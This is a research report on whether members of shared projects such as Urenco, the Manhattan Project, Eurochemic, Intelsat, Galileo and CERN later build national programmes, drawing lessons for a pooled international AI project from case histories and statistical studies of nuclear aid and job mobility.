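France and the United States now have plants that use ETC's centrifuges. Running these plants teaches their operators how to manage a large enrichment plant, which sealing the centrifuges cannot prevent, but not how to make the machines. The Treaty of Cardiff requires the governments to help ETC obtain any centrifuge know-how that the plants generate, so ETC also gains from its customers' experience.

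The arrangement cannot hide the machines from the people who design and build them. ETC can divide the work so that few people see all of it, but some must still know enough to make the parts fit together. Similarly, if an AI project let members use a model but withheld its weights, the staff who trained the model would still know how they had done it.

Schaab would have passed ETC's tests because he was a citizen of a member state, had clearance for secret centrifuge work from 1972, and needed the information to do his job. He also managed his department's classified files until 1980.

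## Four other partnerships whose members later went alone

Urenco's members could have gone alone but chose not to. In four other partnerships, at least one participant built something of its own: Britain and France after the wartime atomic bomb project, France and West Germany alongside the reprocessing company Eurochemic, several states outside the satellite consortium Intelsat, and China alongside Europe's Galileo navigation system. For each, the questions are who took part and in what work, why the state went alone, how long it took, and what the people involved thought the earlier work had saved them. The dates need particular care because several of these national programmes are older than the partnership that supposedly produced them.

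### Britain and the Manhattan Project

Britain decided to build an atomic bomb before it had a partner. Two émigré physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out in 1940 that a bomb was feasible, and by September 1941 Winston Churchill and his chiefs of staff had approved the project. Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, calls Britain the first state to make that decision. But a year later Britain did not have the steel or the skilled workers for even a pilot plant to enrich uranium.

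The British could have joined the Americans earlier, but when President Roosevelt proposed a joint project in 1941, they thought they were ahead and showed no enthusiasm. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had warned that whoever owned an enrichment plant could dictate terms to everyone else. However much he trusted his neighbour, he wrote, he was "very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy". Middle powers now say much the same about American AI. By the time the British changed their minds, the US Army had taken over the American effort and saw little need for them.

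The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 finally combined the British and American efforts. According to Fakley's *The British Mission*, the Americans by then expected to spend more than a billion dollars, while Britain was spending about half a million pounds a year. James Chadwick, the senior British scientist, concluded that Britain should drop its own wartime project and send its people to America, and for two years the partnership absorbed the British programme.

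Fakley counts 19 British scientists at Los Alamos, besides two visiting consultants, and about 35 at Berkeley. Six of those at Los Alamos headed joint groups and a seventh ran a section. But what the British learned in America was a poor match for what Britain later needed. The Berkeley team, the largest, worked on a way of enriching uranium that Britain never adopted for production. Britain later adopted gaseous diffusion instead, but it had withdrawn all its scientists from the American work on that method by the autumn of 1944. Britain's first bomb used plutonium, but the Los Alamos groups that prepared plutonium and studied its chemistry and metallurgy had no British members.

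A laboratory in Montreal, where British, Canadian and French scientists worked on reactors and plutonium, filled part of the gap. John Cockcroft, who ran it from 1944, went home to direct Britain's atomic research centre at Harwell. William Penney, who had worked on explosives and their effects at Los Alamos, led the design of the British bomb. Christopher Hinton, the engineer who built the factories to make the plutonium, had not worked on the American project and had spent the war running explosives factories in Britain. So two of the programme's three leaders had learned in the partnership, and the third brought industrial experience that Britain already had.

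The McMahon Act, which President Truman signed in August 1946, ended the sharing by making it a crime, punishable in some cases by death, to pass on restricted atomic information. The bill had originally allowed some exchange with other countries. But while Congress was debating it in February 1946, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at the Montreal laboratory, later went to prison for his part. Brown says the news helped those who wanted to keep the secrets within the United States, and the heading of one section changed from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". Talks about renewing cooperation continued for years, but what little hope remained ended when Klaus Fuchs was exposed as a spy in February 1950. Leakage by the outsider route therefore helped to break up the partnership, which pushed Britain into going alone.

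The Act was only part of the reason. Britain had begun contingency plans for making plutonium in September 1945, nearly a year before Truman signed the Act. At the secret meeting in January 1947 that launched the weapons programme, the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, said Britain could not accept an American monopoly. He also wanted a British flag on the bomb. The ministers in charge of the economy were not invited to the meeting. Churchill, back in office in 1951, briefly wondered whether Britain might have "the art rather than the article", meaning the know-how without the weapons, but Cherwell talked him out of it.

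Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, five years and nine months after deciding to build one. Fakley says the post-war programme would have taken a very different course without the wartime work, but does not estimate the time saved. Fakley was a Ministry of Defence official and Penney edited the text, so this is probably the closest we will get to the participants' own view. They had some reason to be generous to the United States, because they still depended on it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, praised the British contribution but said the United States could have managed without it.

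Fakley also reports that when the two countries began sharing again in 1958, they found that eleven years of separate work had led them to remarkably similar technology. This makes the debt look smaller. By then Britain had developed a hydrogen bomb, which it had decided to build only in 1954. One British scientist at Los Alamos had joined a group that was already thinking about fusion weapons, but Britain must have worked out most of what it knew about them by 1958 after that. If Britain could do this without American help, it could probably have built the simpler fission bomb without it too, though more slowly.

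### The French scientists in Montreal

Germany had occupied France, so no French government sent anyone to the Manhattan Project, and the French scientists in Montreal worked as part of the British team. Two of them, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski, had belonged to Frédéric Joliot-Curie's laboratory in Paris, one of the first to study nuclear chain reactions. They had fled to England in June 1940 with France's stock of heavy water, a rare material useful in reactors. Pierre Auger, Jules Guéron and Bertrand Goldschmidt joined the Montreal work later.

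Kowarski then led the construction of Canada's first reactor, which started up in September 1945. A month later Charles de Gaulle's government created France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, and Kowarski went home to lead the construction of France's first reactor, which started up in December 1948. Goldschmidt, who had worked on plutonium chemistry in Montreal, took charge of chemistry at the CEA, and his team isolated the first French plutonium in 1949. This is a clear example of people taking home skills they had practised in a shared project.

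France took much longer to build a bomb, testing its first in February 1960, more than fourteen years after founding the CEA. The delay was mostly political. Joliot-Curie, the commission's first scientific head, opposed nuclear weapons. The government dismissed him in 1950 but did not seriously prepare to build a bomb until the mid-1950s. The French also had not learned weapon design at Montreal, where the work was on reactors and chemistry.

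France would very probably have had an atomic programme without Montreal. Its scientists were among the leaders in 1939, and Halban and Kowarski brought the British know-how as well as heavy water. Montreal gave them at most about three years' practice, when they could have done little in Paris. At a guess, it brought the French reactor forward by a few years and made much less difference to the date of the bomb.

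### Eurochemic and the plants its members built

The founders of Eurochemic, unlike those of the wartime project, meant it to teach its members. The company reprocessed spent reactor fuel, separating out the uranium and plutonium that can be used again. Its formal purposes included training specialists, according to *European Company for the Chemical Processing of Irradiated Fuels*, from the Historical Archives of the European Union. Twelve European governments founded it in December 1957, and Spain joined in 1959. The plant, near Mol, had 378 staff of thirteen nationalities when it opened in July 1966, according to *Eurochemic*, a brochure from Belgoprocess, the Belgian company that later took over the site. Contractors from the member states built different parts of the plant so that firms, as well as scientists, could learn.

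Members were free to use what they learned. Scheinman (2004), in *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, an essay first published in 1981, finds that none of the four main European nuclear consortia, including Urenco, made members give up national work on the technology. Urenco's treaty did restrict the technology's commercial use, but Eurochemic had no ban on parallel work of any kind. Scheinman therefore considers Eurochemic a success by its own standards but a poor model for stopping a technology from spreading. An expert group convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reached the same judgement, but it took much of the wording from Scheinman, so it hardly counts as a second opinion.

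Soon after the plant opened, France and West Germany left to pursue industrial reprocessing on their own, according to Belgoprocess. It looks like a textbook case of members learning and leaving, until one checks the dates. The European Nuclear Society lists these plants:

| Plant | Owner | Capacity, tonnes a year | Period of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoule | France | 600 | 1958–1997 |
| Mol | Eurochemic | 60 | 1966–1974 |
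| La Hague, first plant | France | 800 | 1966–1974 |
| Karlsruhe | West Germany | 35 | 1971–1990 |

France opened Marcoule two years before the foundation stone of Eurochemic's plant was laid at Mol. Its own plant at La Hague started in the same year as Eurochemic's, with more than thirteen times the capacity. France joined Eurochemic with expertise to teach its partners. It may have gained useful research there, but its national programme did not come from the partnership.

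West Germany is a better candidate. Its plant at Karlsruhe opened five years after the one at Mol, and *Operating experience with WAK*, a paper from the plant's operating company, says its main purpose was to gain operating experience for a much larger plant. While the Germans were planning it, experts still disagreed about which reprocessing method was best, and Eurochemic was trying out several fuels and techniques. Eurochemic probably trained some of the people West Germany needed and helped it avoid dead ends. But it did not give West Germany the idea, because the Karlsruhe research centre had included laboratories for this kind of chemistry in its plans since 1956, before Eurochemic existed.

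The large German plant never opened, and a deal to share out customers did more to prevent it than a shared laboratory had done to bring it about. In October 1971 British, French and German reprocessing firms formed a group called United Reprocessors because they feared that Europe would have more plants than it needed. (Scheinman describes all three countries as partners in Eurochemic too, but Belgoprocess's list of members does not include Britain.) The group planned to fill the British and French plants before a big German one followed, and one of its first acts was to persuade the Germans to wait. By the time their turn came, they faced strong opposition from environmental and anti-nuclear groups, and the industry gave up in 1989.

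*History of the Eurochemic Company, 1956-1990* (1996), from the project's parent body, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, credits the company with training large numbers of specialists and spreading the technology among the advanced countries of western Europe. It adds that competition from national plants kept the company from fulfilling its founders' hope that it would become the core of a European industry. In *Eurochemic 1956-90*, the agency also praises the training and regrets the failure to agree on a joint industrial policy. National programmes did more to end Eurochemic than it did to start them, although slow growth in nuclear power and the need for many governments to agree on every budget also contributed to its end.

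Trained staff often returned to countries that had no reprocessing work for them. Of the thirteen members, only France went on to reprocess fuel commercially at home. Belgium agreed in 1978 to take over the Mol plant for domestic use but never restarted it, even though it had a finished building and an experienced workforce. Most members found it cheaper to send their fuel to France or Britain, or not to reprocess it at all. A pooled AI project could break up in the same way, leaving several members with good engineers but governments that prefer to buy from whoever is ahead.

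Eurodif, a French-led enrichment consortium of the 1970s, took the opposite approach. Belgium, Italy, Spain and Iran bought shares and received enriched uranium in return, while France alone held the sensitive technology. Under this "black box" arrangement, none of the other partners learned how to build the plant. Iran fell out with the consortium after its 1979 revolution, and Iranian officials have since cited the dispute as a reason not to rely on foreign suppliers. It may have given Iran one more reason to want its own enrichment capability. Iran later bought centrifuge know-how from A. Q. Khan's network.

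### Intelsat and the states that wanted their own satellites

Intelsat set up the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States, several European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in 1964. European governments had considered threatening to set up a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they negotiated for the best terms they could get. The fullest account of Intelsat's rules for this report's purposes is *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) by Forethought, a research group that considers Intelsat a promising model for a shared AI project.

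Those terms seemed likely to help members learn the technology. Members had free access to all inventions and technical data from the project. They could also win contracts in proportion to what they had invested, but only if their price and quality were competitive. In the 1960s that condition favoured American firms, because a company that had never built a communications satellite could rarely compete to build one. The American company Hughes made the first Intelsat satellite, and European firms got work mainly as subcontractors. The British Aircraft Corporation, for example, made parts for Hughes's Intelsat IV satellites in the late 1960s and early 1970s.

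Subcontracting taught European firms something about building to American standards, but probably much less about designing and managing a whole satellite. Free access to documents would not have taught them the rest, if Harry Collins is right about how laser builders learned. Few members sent engineers to work on the system for years, the way Britain had sent physicists to Los Alamos. Members mostly contributed delegates, money and telephone traffic. From 1965 the US government also had a policy of withholding help from allies who wanted to develop communications satellites outside Intelsat.

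European firms learned from Intelsat, but they learned more elsewhere. Western Europe's joint space agencies gave each member contracts roughly in line with its contribution, which costs more than open competition but gives inexperienced firms practice. Britain's Marconi company built a military communications satellite, launched in 1974, with direct help from an American firm.

Intelsat's interim agreements disallowed regional systems, and the United States wanted to keep that rule. But it had accepted from the start that it would have to renegotiate, and the definitive agreements of 1973 limited its share of the vote, initially 60.1 per cent, to 40 per cent. The new agreements still referred to a single global system but included a procedure for setting up others. A member planning an international system had to consult Intelsat on whether it would interfere with the shared satellites or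 do the organisation serious economic harm. Intelsat could recommend against the plan but not forbid it.

Domestic systems began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. These systems are weaker evidence of leakage than they look, because a state can own a satellite system without knowing how to build one. Canada launched its own domestic satellite in 1972 and Indonesia in 1976, but both bought their satellites from Hughes. The same confusion could arise with AI if a government announced a "national model" that a foreign lab had trained for it.

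France and West Germany built an experimental satellite, Symphonie, which went into orbit in December 1974, ten years after the interim agreements. They had no rocket that could launch it, and the United States agreed to do so only if they did not use it commercially in competition with Intelsat. The condition was meant to protect the shared system, but it strengthened France's case for an independent European rocket, which France had wanted well before then. European governments agreed in 1973 to develop the rocket that became Ariane.

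Even then, the Europeans worked together. Two countries built Symphonie, a larger group built Ariane, and Eutelsat, the European rival to Intelsat, was another consortium. They left one shared system for others that they controlled. If a member of a pooled AI project became unhappy with its strongest partner, it might do the same, in which case the number of national programmes would not rise.

### China, Galileo and BeiDou

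A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from tiny differences in when signals from several satellites arrive, so each satellite needs an extremely accurate clock. The European Union planned Galileo, its own satellite navigation system, to avoid depending on GPS, which the US military controls. China joined the project in October 2003, promising €200 million. In 2020 China completed its own worldwide system, BeiDou, and some Western commentators have concluded that it used Galileo to get the technology.

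BeiDou is older than that partnership. China approved the programme in 1994 and launched its first two navigation satellites in 2000 and a third in May 2003, five months before it signed the agreement with the EU. This first generation covered only China and its surroundings and, unlike Galileo, required the user's device to send a signal back. Chinese engineers could not learn everything they needed for a system like Galileo from building it. Any European help would have gone to BeiDou's second generation, which China began in 2004.

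Some transfers are undisputed. The two sides opened a joint training centre in Beijing, and Chinese organisations received contracts for parts of Galileo's development, many for ground equipment and applications. The Swiss company that made atomic clocks for Galileo also sold clocks to China, which flew some of them on its early second-generation satellites. China could have tried to make this commercial purchase without joining Galileo, though membership may have made the firm more willing to sell and officials less inclined to object.

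No public evidence comparable to the Dutch files on Khan supports the more serious charge that China joined Galileo to copy it, or that its staff took restricted designs home. The EU excluded Chinese participants from Galileo's encrypted service for governments from the beginning. Similarities between the European and Chinese systems' signals do not prove copying either, because navigation agencies publish the format of their open signals and negotiate to make them compatible so that one receiver can use several systems.

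China seems to have pursued both the European programme and its own from the start. It began work on its own second-generation system in 2004, the year after it joined the European programme, so it had something to fall back on when it had to choose. Those dates do not fit the claim that exclusion drove China to go alone. There is still some truth in China's complaint that Europe took its money and then shut it out. A new EU body took over the programme at the start of 2007, China had no seat on it, and European rules later kept Chinese firms from bidding for the main contracts.

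China launched the first satellite of BeiDou's second generation in April 2007 and opened a regional service at the end of 2012, eight years after starting. The worldwide service followed in July 2020. Europe's clocks, and perhaps its training, may have saved China some time on the second generation. But China had the money, the rockets and a strong military reason to build BeiDou anyway, so European help probably had almost no effect on whether it did.

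### CERN, where the rival machines did not follow

The particle physics laboratory CERN has trained thousands of engineers and physicists from its member states, and it publishes its results openly. Yet no member has built a rival to CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, which suggests that know-how alone is not enough to produce national programmes.

CERN's members kept smaller national machines, and West Germany's laboratory in Hamburg built several that led the world in their class. These mostly complemented CERN's by colliding different particles. Elsewhere, CERN replaced national work. Britain closed its main proton accelerator in 1978 and concentrated on experiments at CERN. Membership gave physicists access to the best machine, and a large accelerator brings no profit or military advantage, so governments had little reason to pay for a second one.

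In an informal history of CERN, Seifert argues that the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi worked to establish the laboratory partly to stop Europe's scientists from leaving for the United States, and that American officials backed it partly to draw European talent away from weapons. Seifert guesses that this may have delayed the French bomb by two to ten years, but jokingly labels the piece as near propaganda. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with France's experience. Auger and Kowarski, two of the men usually credited with founding CERN, had already helped to set up the CEA, and the French programme carried on without them. But the mechanism is plausible, because a good shared laboratory gives people like Amaldi, who had turned down a chair in Chicago, somewhere else to work.

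Unlike an accelerator, a frontier AI model can be sold and put to military use, so a member of a shared AI project might want its own model at home even if the shared one worked well.

### How the five compare

| Partnership and state | Who took part, and in what | Why it went alone | How long it took | What it gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project: Britain | Over 50 scientists at Los Alamos and Berkeley, and others in Montreal | American secrecy law, prestige, fear of dependence | 5 years 9 months from decision to first test | Two of its three leaders, and much of its weapon know-how |
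| Manhattan Project: France | A few scientists in Montreal, on reactors and plutonium | Energy and prestige at first, a bomb later | 3 years to a reactor, 14 to a first test | Leaders for its first reactor and its chemistry |
| Eurochemic: West Germany | Part of a staff of 378, learning to reprocess fuel | It wanted its own industry | Pilot plant 5 years after Mol opened, never a commercial one | Trained specialists |
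| Intelsat: France and West Germany | Delegates and subcontractors | To escape an American-led system | 10 years from joining to their own joint satellite | Technical data and some experience |
| Galileo: China | Trainees and contractors | It already had a programme and lost its place in Galileo | 8 years to a regional service | Some training, and perhaps easier access to clocks |
| CERN: all members | Thousands of physicists and engineers | None did, for the largest machines | Not applicable | A shared machine better than any they had at home |

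The evidence for the last column is thin. Participants generally agreed that the earlier work had helped but rarely said by how much, and they had reasons to slant their answers. A former partner may want credit for its independence, or may still want something from its old allies. The dates are more reliable, and they suggest that Britain, France (in both its cases) and China were already committed to the technology, or leading in it, before they joined. None of the members in the table joined a partnership as a complete beginner, learned the technology there and then built the same thing alone.

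People gained the most skill when they did the work themselves, as Kowarski did, while delegates and subcontractors gained much less. Several of the break-ups also involved restrictions by a stronger partner: the McMahon Act, the conditions on Symphonie and China's exclusion from Galileo. In the *m* × *a* model, these restrictions raised the members' motive while the partnership was raising their ability, or afterwards.

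But these cases are a poor guide to how often members of shared projects later build national programmes, because historians remember them for what followed. Suppose governments had set up thirty pooled projects with five members each, and ten of those 150 members later built a national programme. In the four most striking examples, a national programme would have followed every time, but the true rate would be one member in fifteen. To learn anything about cause, someone would still have to compare that rate with the rate among similar states that stayed out. Choosing striking cases also misses members that tried and failed, as Yugoslavia did after its scientists had trained abroad.

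One remedy is to count every member of a project instead of only those that left. Most of Eurochemic's thirteen members never built a reprocessing plant of any size, and most of Intelsat's never built a satellite. The Montreal laboratory is an even better comparison because it trained people from three countries together. Britain and France went on to build bombs. Canada hosted the laboratory, kept its reactors and had the uranium, and by the late 1940s it probably had a better chance than France of making a weapon. But its government had announced in December 1945 that it had no intention of making one, and Canada developed nuclear power stations instead.

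## Statistical studies of nuclear aid, joint ventures and job moves

Unlike most case histories, statistical studies can include the states and firms where nothing happened. None covers a pooled AI project, so the closest evidence is on know-how passed on through nuclear aid between governments, factories run jointly by foreign and local firms, and skilled workers changing jobs.

### What nuclear aid seems to do

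*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examines more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements that governments signed between 1950 and 2000. States that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to acquire a bomb, especially if they faced military threats. Even training nuclear scientists raised the likelihood, and Fuhrmann concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof". If he is right about training, a pooled project should worry anyone who wants fewer national programmes, because it would train people more thoroughly than most of these agreements did.

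But an agreement is a poor measure of what anyone learned. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor. Their agreements may show little more than government interest.

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied a narrower kind of help, which he calls sensitive: help with the weapon itself, a significant supply of weapons-grade material, or help with plants that could make such material. He left out scientific exchanges and ordinary reactors. His data cover 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He used regression to compare cases while allowing for measured differences between them, including wealth, industry, military rivalries and alliances.

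Sensitive nuclear help raised a state's risk of getting the bomb in any given year by 711 per cent. A state with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year without help would have about an 8 in 1,000 chance with it, or roughly 8 per cent instead of 1 per cent over ten years. Industry mattered even more, as states that made their own steel and could generate enough electricity had about 31 times the risk of otherwise similar states that fell short.

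The estimate for aid is very imprecise, because only nine states got the bomb in those years and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help. Given Kroenig's standard error, the true effect could plausibly range from a doubling of the risk to a 28-fold increase. The finding held when he dropped each of the three countries in turn. But nine of the twelve states that received sensitive help still had no bomb in 2000, though one of them, North Korea, tested one in 2006.

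None of the twelve recipient states got its help from a pooled project. The data exclude Urenco's members, and Pakistan is listed because of aid from France and China, not because of what Khan took from Urenco in the Netherlands, the project's best-known leak. Kroenig's study also cannot separate the effect of people from that of equipment, because it counts designs, machinery and experienced staff together as one case of aid. When China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, for example, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working. The study also counts a state as aided permanently after its first help, although skills fade.

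Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) studied the technical aid that the International Atomic Energy Agency gave its members from 1972 to 2000. They separated projects on nuclear fuel and reactors from projects on subjects such as medicine and farming. The average state had 0.7 fuel and reactor projects under way at a time. Raising that number to about four increased a typical state's predicted chance of having a weapons programme in a given year from 0.14 to 0.75 per cent. Once Brown and Kaplow had allowed for this aid, neither Fuhrmann's agreements nor Kroenig's sensitive help made a clear difference. Their data start later than Kroenig's, and they measured whether states had a weapons programme rather than whether they got the bomb, so their results do not directly contradict his. But they suggest that findings in this field depend heavily on the period studied and on which other factors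 a researcher includes.

### Why states that want weapons also get aid

All these findings could arise even if aid had no effect, because wanting a bomb leads states to seek help. Statisticians call this reverse causation. In an invented example, 20 of 100 states want a bomb, and four of those 20 will succeed whether or not anyone helps them.

| | States | States that get the bomb |
|---|---|---|
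| Want a bomb and receive aid | 15 | 3 |
| Want a bomb and receive no aid | 5 | 1 |
| Do not want a bomb and receive aid | 15 | 0 |
| Do not want a bomb and receive no aid | 65 | 0 |

In this example, 3 of the 30 states that received aid got the bomb (10 per cent), compared with 1 of the 70 that received none (1.4 per cent). Aid had no effect, but a researcher who could not tell which states wanted a bomb would conclude that it multiplied the risk by seven.

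Donors can add to the problem by deliberately helping states that are considering nuclear weapons. *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* uses a mathematical model to explain why governments that oppose proliferation give these states technical help. In the model, the help speeds up a weapons programme, but the donor also learns how competent the recipient is, and therefore what it would have to offer the recipient to stop.

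Kroenig tried to address this problem in two ways. He first compared only the 18 states that had a weapons programme at some point, all of which presumably wanted a bomb. The estimated effect of aid fell from 711 to 338 per cent, which suggests that differences in motive explained part of the original figure. The lower estimate is still large, at a little over four times the risk, but with so few states the true effect could plausibly be close to zero.

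Kroenig then matched years in which a state had received aid with similar years in states that had not, and the effect rose to more than 1,200 per cent. But matching can only account for measured differences, and there is no good measure of how badly a government wants a bomb. This is a concern because Kroenig also found, in his work on suppliers, that states are more likely to give sensitive help to a country that shares an enemy with them, and a country with a dangerous enemy has more reason to want a bomb.

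Brown and Kaplow instead tested whether aid came before weapons programmes, as it should if aid encourages them. They found some evidence that states with more fuel and reactor projects were more likely to start a weapons programme three years later, although it was weaker than the evidence for a one-year gap. Aid three years earlier did not predict whether a state would continue an existing programme. Brown and Kaplow think that influence probably runs in both directions, with aid making some states more likely to start a programme and states that have started one seeking more aid. Even with a three-year gap, the direction of influence remains uncertain, because a government may plan a programme long before it formally approves one.

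A comparison between members and non-members of a pooled AI project would have the same bias, since most members would already have wanted frontier AI.

### When help holds a programme back

In *Stop Helping Me* (2013), the political scientist Alexander Montgomery argues that nuclear assistance sometimes impedes the programme it is meant to help. According to Kroenig, Montgomery had already argued in 2005 that states which receive help still struggle if they lack the tacit knowledge that comes from long experience of production. Libya fits this argument well, since it bought much of its equipment from Khan's network but never got a full plant to work. A programme can also lose its best people through training, as Hymans found in Yugoslavia.

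Kroenig and Montgomery could both be right. Aid could have a large average effect because it greatly helped a few well-run programmes, while most recipients gained little or wasted years on technology they could not master. If so, the average effect of a pooled AI project on its members would be a bad guide to its effect on any one of them, which would depend heavily on whether that member could manage a large technical organisation at home.

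Miller considers motive. A nuclear power programme trains engineers and gives a state much of the industry it would need for weapons, so it might lead to a weapons programme. He tested this with data from 1954 to 2000, in which each observation is one country in one year. The number of weapons programmes in the table is calculated from the rates he reports.

| State of the country's power reactors | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Chance per year |
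|---|---|---|---|
| At least one operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| None operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| At least one operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

The result depends on how a nuclear power programme is defined. States with a working reactor were slightly less likely than other states to start a weapons programme, but states with a reactor either working or under construction were more than twice as likely to start one. Miller ran nine regressions with different definitions and controls. In seven, having a power programme was associated with a lower likelihood of starting a weapons programme, but none of the nine results was statistically significant.

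Miller admits that his data have little power to detect an effect. The rate for working reactors in the table rests on a single country, Argentina, and scholars disagree about whether it ever meant to build a bomb. So his study is good evidence against a very large effect of power programmes, but it cannot rule out a moderate one. He also left out research reactors, where many countries train their nuclear scientists.

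His explanation is more useful here than his regressions. A power programme makes a state better able to build weapons, but it also exposes the state to foreign pressure. Outsiders watch it more closely. American intelligence underestimated a weapons programme in 15 per cent of its assessments when the country also had power reactors, and in 52 per cent when it did not. States that pursued weapons alongside nuclear power were under American sanctions in 29 per cent of years, against 9 per cent for states that pursued weapons without it. A state with a power programme also has more to lose. In 1977, when the United States pressed Taiwan over its nuclear work, most of the Taiwanese officials at a meeting said they had to give in. Nuclear plants would soon supply half of the island's electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel.

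A member of a pooled AI project could be in Taiwan's position if its companies and ministries depended on the shared model. The other members could threaten to cut off its access, and the United States could threaten its chip supply. But they would need to care enough about stopping a national programme to do so. Washington has spent decades trying to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and no government has made a comparable effort to stop its allies from building AI. Partners might welcome a member's national programme if it gave them another supplier.

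Suppliers can also require promises in return for aid. Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, notes that after India's nuclear test of 1974 most major suppliers would help only states that joined non-proliferation agreements. She argues from case studies that the offer of technology persuaded governments to sign, which made it harder for them to seek weapons later. If so, a comparison of aided and unaided states misses part of the benefit, because unaided states also benefit when more countries sign. Urenco's members accepted such limits in return for their partners' know-how, and the founders of an AI project could ask its members to do the same.

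### Foreign car makers and their Chinese partners

In most of these nuclear cases, one government helped another and then left. A joint venture is closer to a pooled project because the partners work together for years. For decades, China let foreign car makers build cars there only through joint ventures with Chinese firms. It also limited the foreign share to half, a rule it dropped for passenger cars in 2022. The Chinese partners also made cars under their own brands, and China hoped they would learn from the joint ventures.

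In *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, the economists Jie Bai, Panle Barwick, Shengmao Cao and Shanjun Li tested whether joint ventures with foreign carmakers helped Chinese firms make better cars. They used the research firm J.D. Power's surveys of car owners from 2001 to 2014, which scored each model on many aspects of quality. Chinese cars improved a great deal in those years, but this doesn't show that joint ventures were the cause, because Chinese firms without a foreign partner were improving too, and foreign companies may have picked the best Chinese firms as partners.

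The economists compared each car's strengths and weaknesses instead of its overall quality. If a joint venture's cars have excellent engines and poor air conditioning, and its Chinese parent learns from it, the parent's own cars should also come to have better engines than air conditioning. A firm that was simply well managed would tend to do well at both. The economists then checked whether a Chinese firm's cars resembled those of its own joint venture more closely than other Chinese firms' cars did. This removes anything the whole industry was learning and leaves only the extra know-how from the partnership.

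They found that the affiliated firms did pick up the particular strengths of their joint ventures. They also checked whether the pattern arose because similar firms had chosen each other or sold to the same customers, and concluded that it did not. But the method shows only that the cars became alike in their strengths, not that they became good. A 2020 version of the paper concluded that shared ownership helped firms to learn, but that most of the improvement in quality came through other routes.

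Data on careers and parts suppliers suggest that workers who changed firms and suppliers that served several car makers were both important channels for spreading knowledge. In the 2020 version, the economists reported that neither channel depended on ownership. An engineer could leave a joint venture for a rival of its Chinese parent, and a supplier that had learned to meet a foreign firm's standards could sell better parts to any car maker. The two channels are hard to separate completely, because an engineer who moves may recommend a supplier from the old job.

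Some of China's most successful private car makers, such as Geely and Great Wall, grew up outside the state-owned groups that ran the main joint ventures. Similarly, the members of a pooled AI project might learn the most directly, but a fast-growing company in a non-member state could hire the project's engineers and make better use of them. The comparison is weakest for suppliers, as it was in Khan's case.

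Almost all the Chinese partners already made cars or had a government that was determined they should. The study therefore measures how much better they became at making cars, which they were going to do anyway. It cannot show whether a joint venture would have led a country without a car industry to build its own.

### Workers who change jobs

In *Is Labor Mobility a Channel for Spillovers from Multinationals?* (2011), Ragnhild Balsvik used records linking workers to employers in Norwegian manufacturing during the 1990s to follow people who moved from multinationals to non-multinational plants. She compared them with colleagues at their new plants who had never worked for a multinational.

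Workers with that experience contributed 20 to 25 per cent more to their plant's productivity than workers without it. Their pay did not rise by as much, so their new employers gained some of the know-how without paying for it.

People who change jobs may differ from those who stay, and multinationals may hire better workers. Balsvik controlled for lasting differences between workers, including ones her data did not measure, and the advantage remained. She could not rule out that people moved when they found a job that suited their skills. If so, a worker randomly assigned to the same plant would have contributed less.

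The evidence on AI staff is newer, and the effects look smaller. In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) used online career histories to follow 3,502 listed American companies from 2010 to 2023. They scored each company by the average share of staff working on AI at the firms from which it had recently hired AI workers. A company that took half its AI recruits from a firm where 1 per cent of staff worked on AI and half from a firm where 3 per cent did would score 2 per cent. They then tested whether companies with higher scores sold more than others with the same capital, materials and number of staff.

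Companies with higher scores sold slightly more. The coefficient was 0.005, so a company whose score doubled would sell about 0.35 per cent more, or about $3.5 million a year for a company with sales of $1 billion. When Wang and colleagues allowed for know-how that came with other IT workers, the coefficient fell to 0.002 and the gain to about $1.4 million. They argue that the effect is large relative to the number of AI staff, who made up only about 0.2 per cent of the workforce, a tenth of the share that earlier researchers had found for IT staff.

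The main weakness is that Wang and colleagues mostly compared different companies in the same industry rather than tracking changes within each one. A well-run company may both sell more and recruit more easily from AI-intensive firms. So they used differences in how strictly American states enforce agreements that stop workers from joining a competitor. Those laws affect who can move but should have little direct effect on the hiring company's sales. The effect remained, which makes a purely accidental link less likely.

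Wang and colleagues also found that the gains came mainly from recruits whose old employers had few layers of management or experimented a lot. These recruits had typically held broader jobs, which fits the earlier argument that staff learn less from a pooled project if each has a narrow task. But the paper measures how flat a firm is by dividing its number of employees by its levels of management, so a huge company can count as very flat. The reported scores also run only from 0 to 12, which is hard to reconcile with that definition, since a firm with 1,200 staff and 12 levels should score 100. The finding is plausible, but these problems make the evidence for it weak.

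Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used similar records for listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They ranked companies by PageRank, which gives a company a high score if it hires AI staff from other high-scoring companies. When a company's score rose by one standard deviation, its market value including debt was about 2.3 per cent higher the following year.

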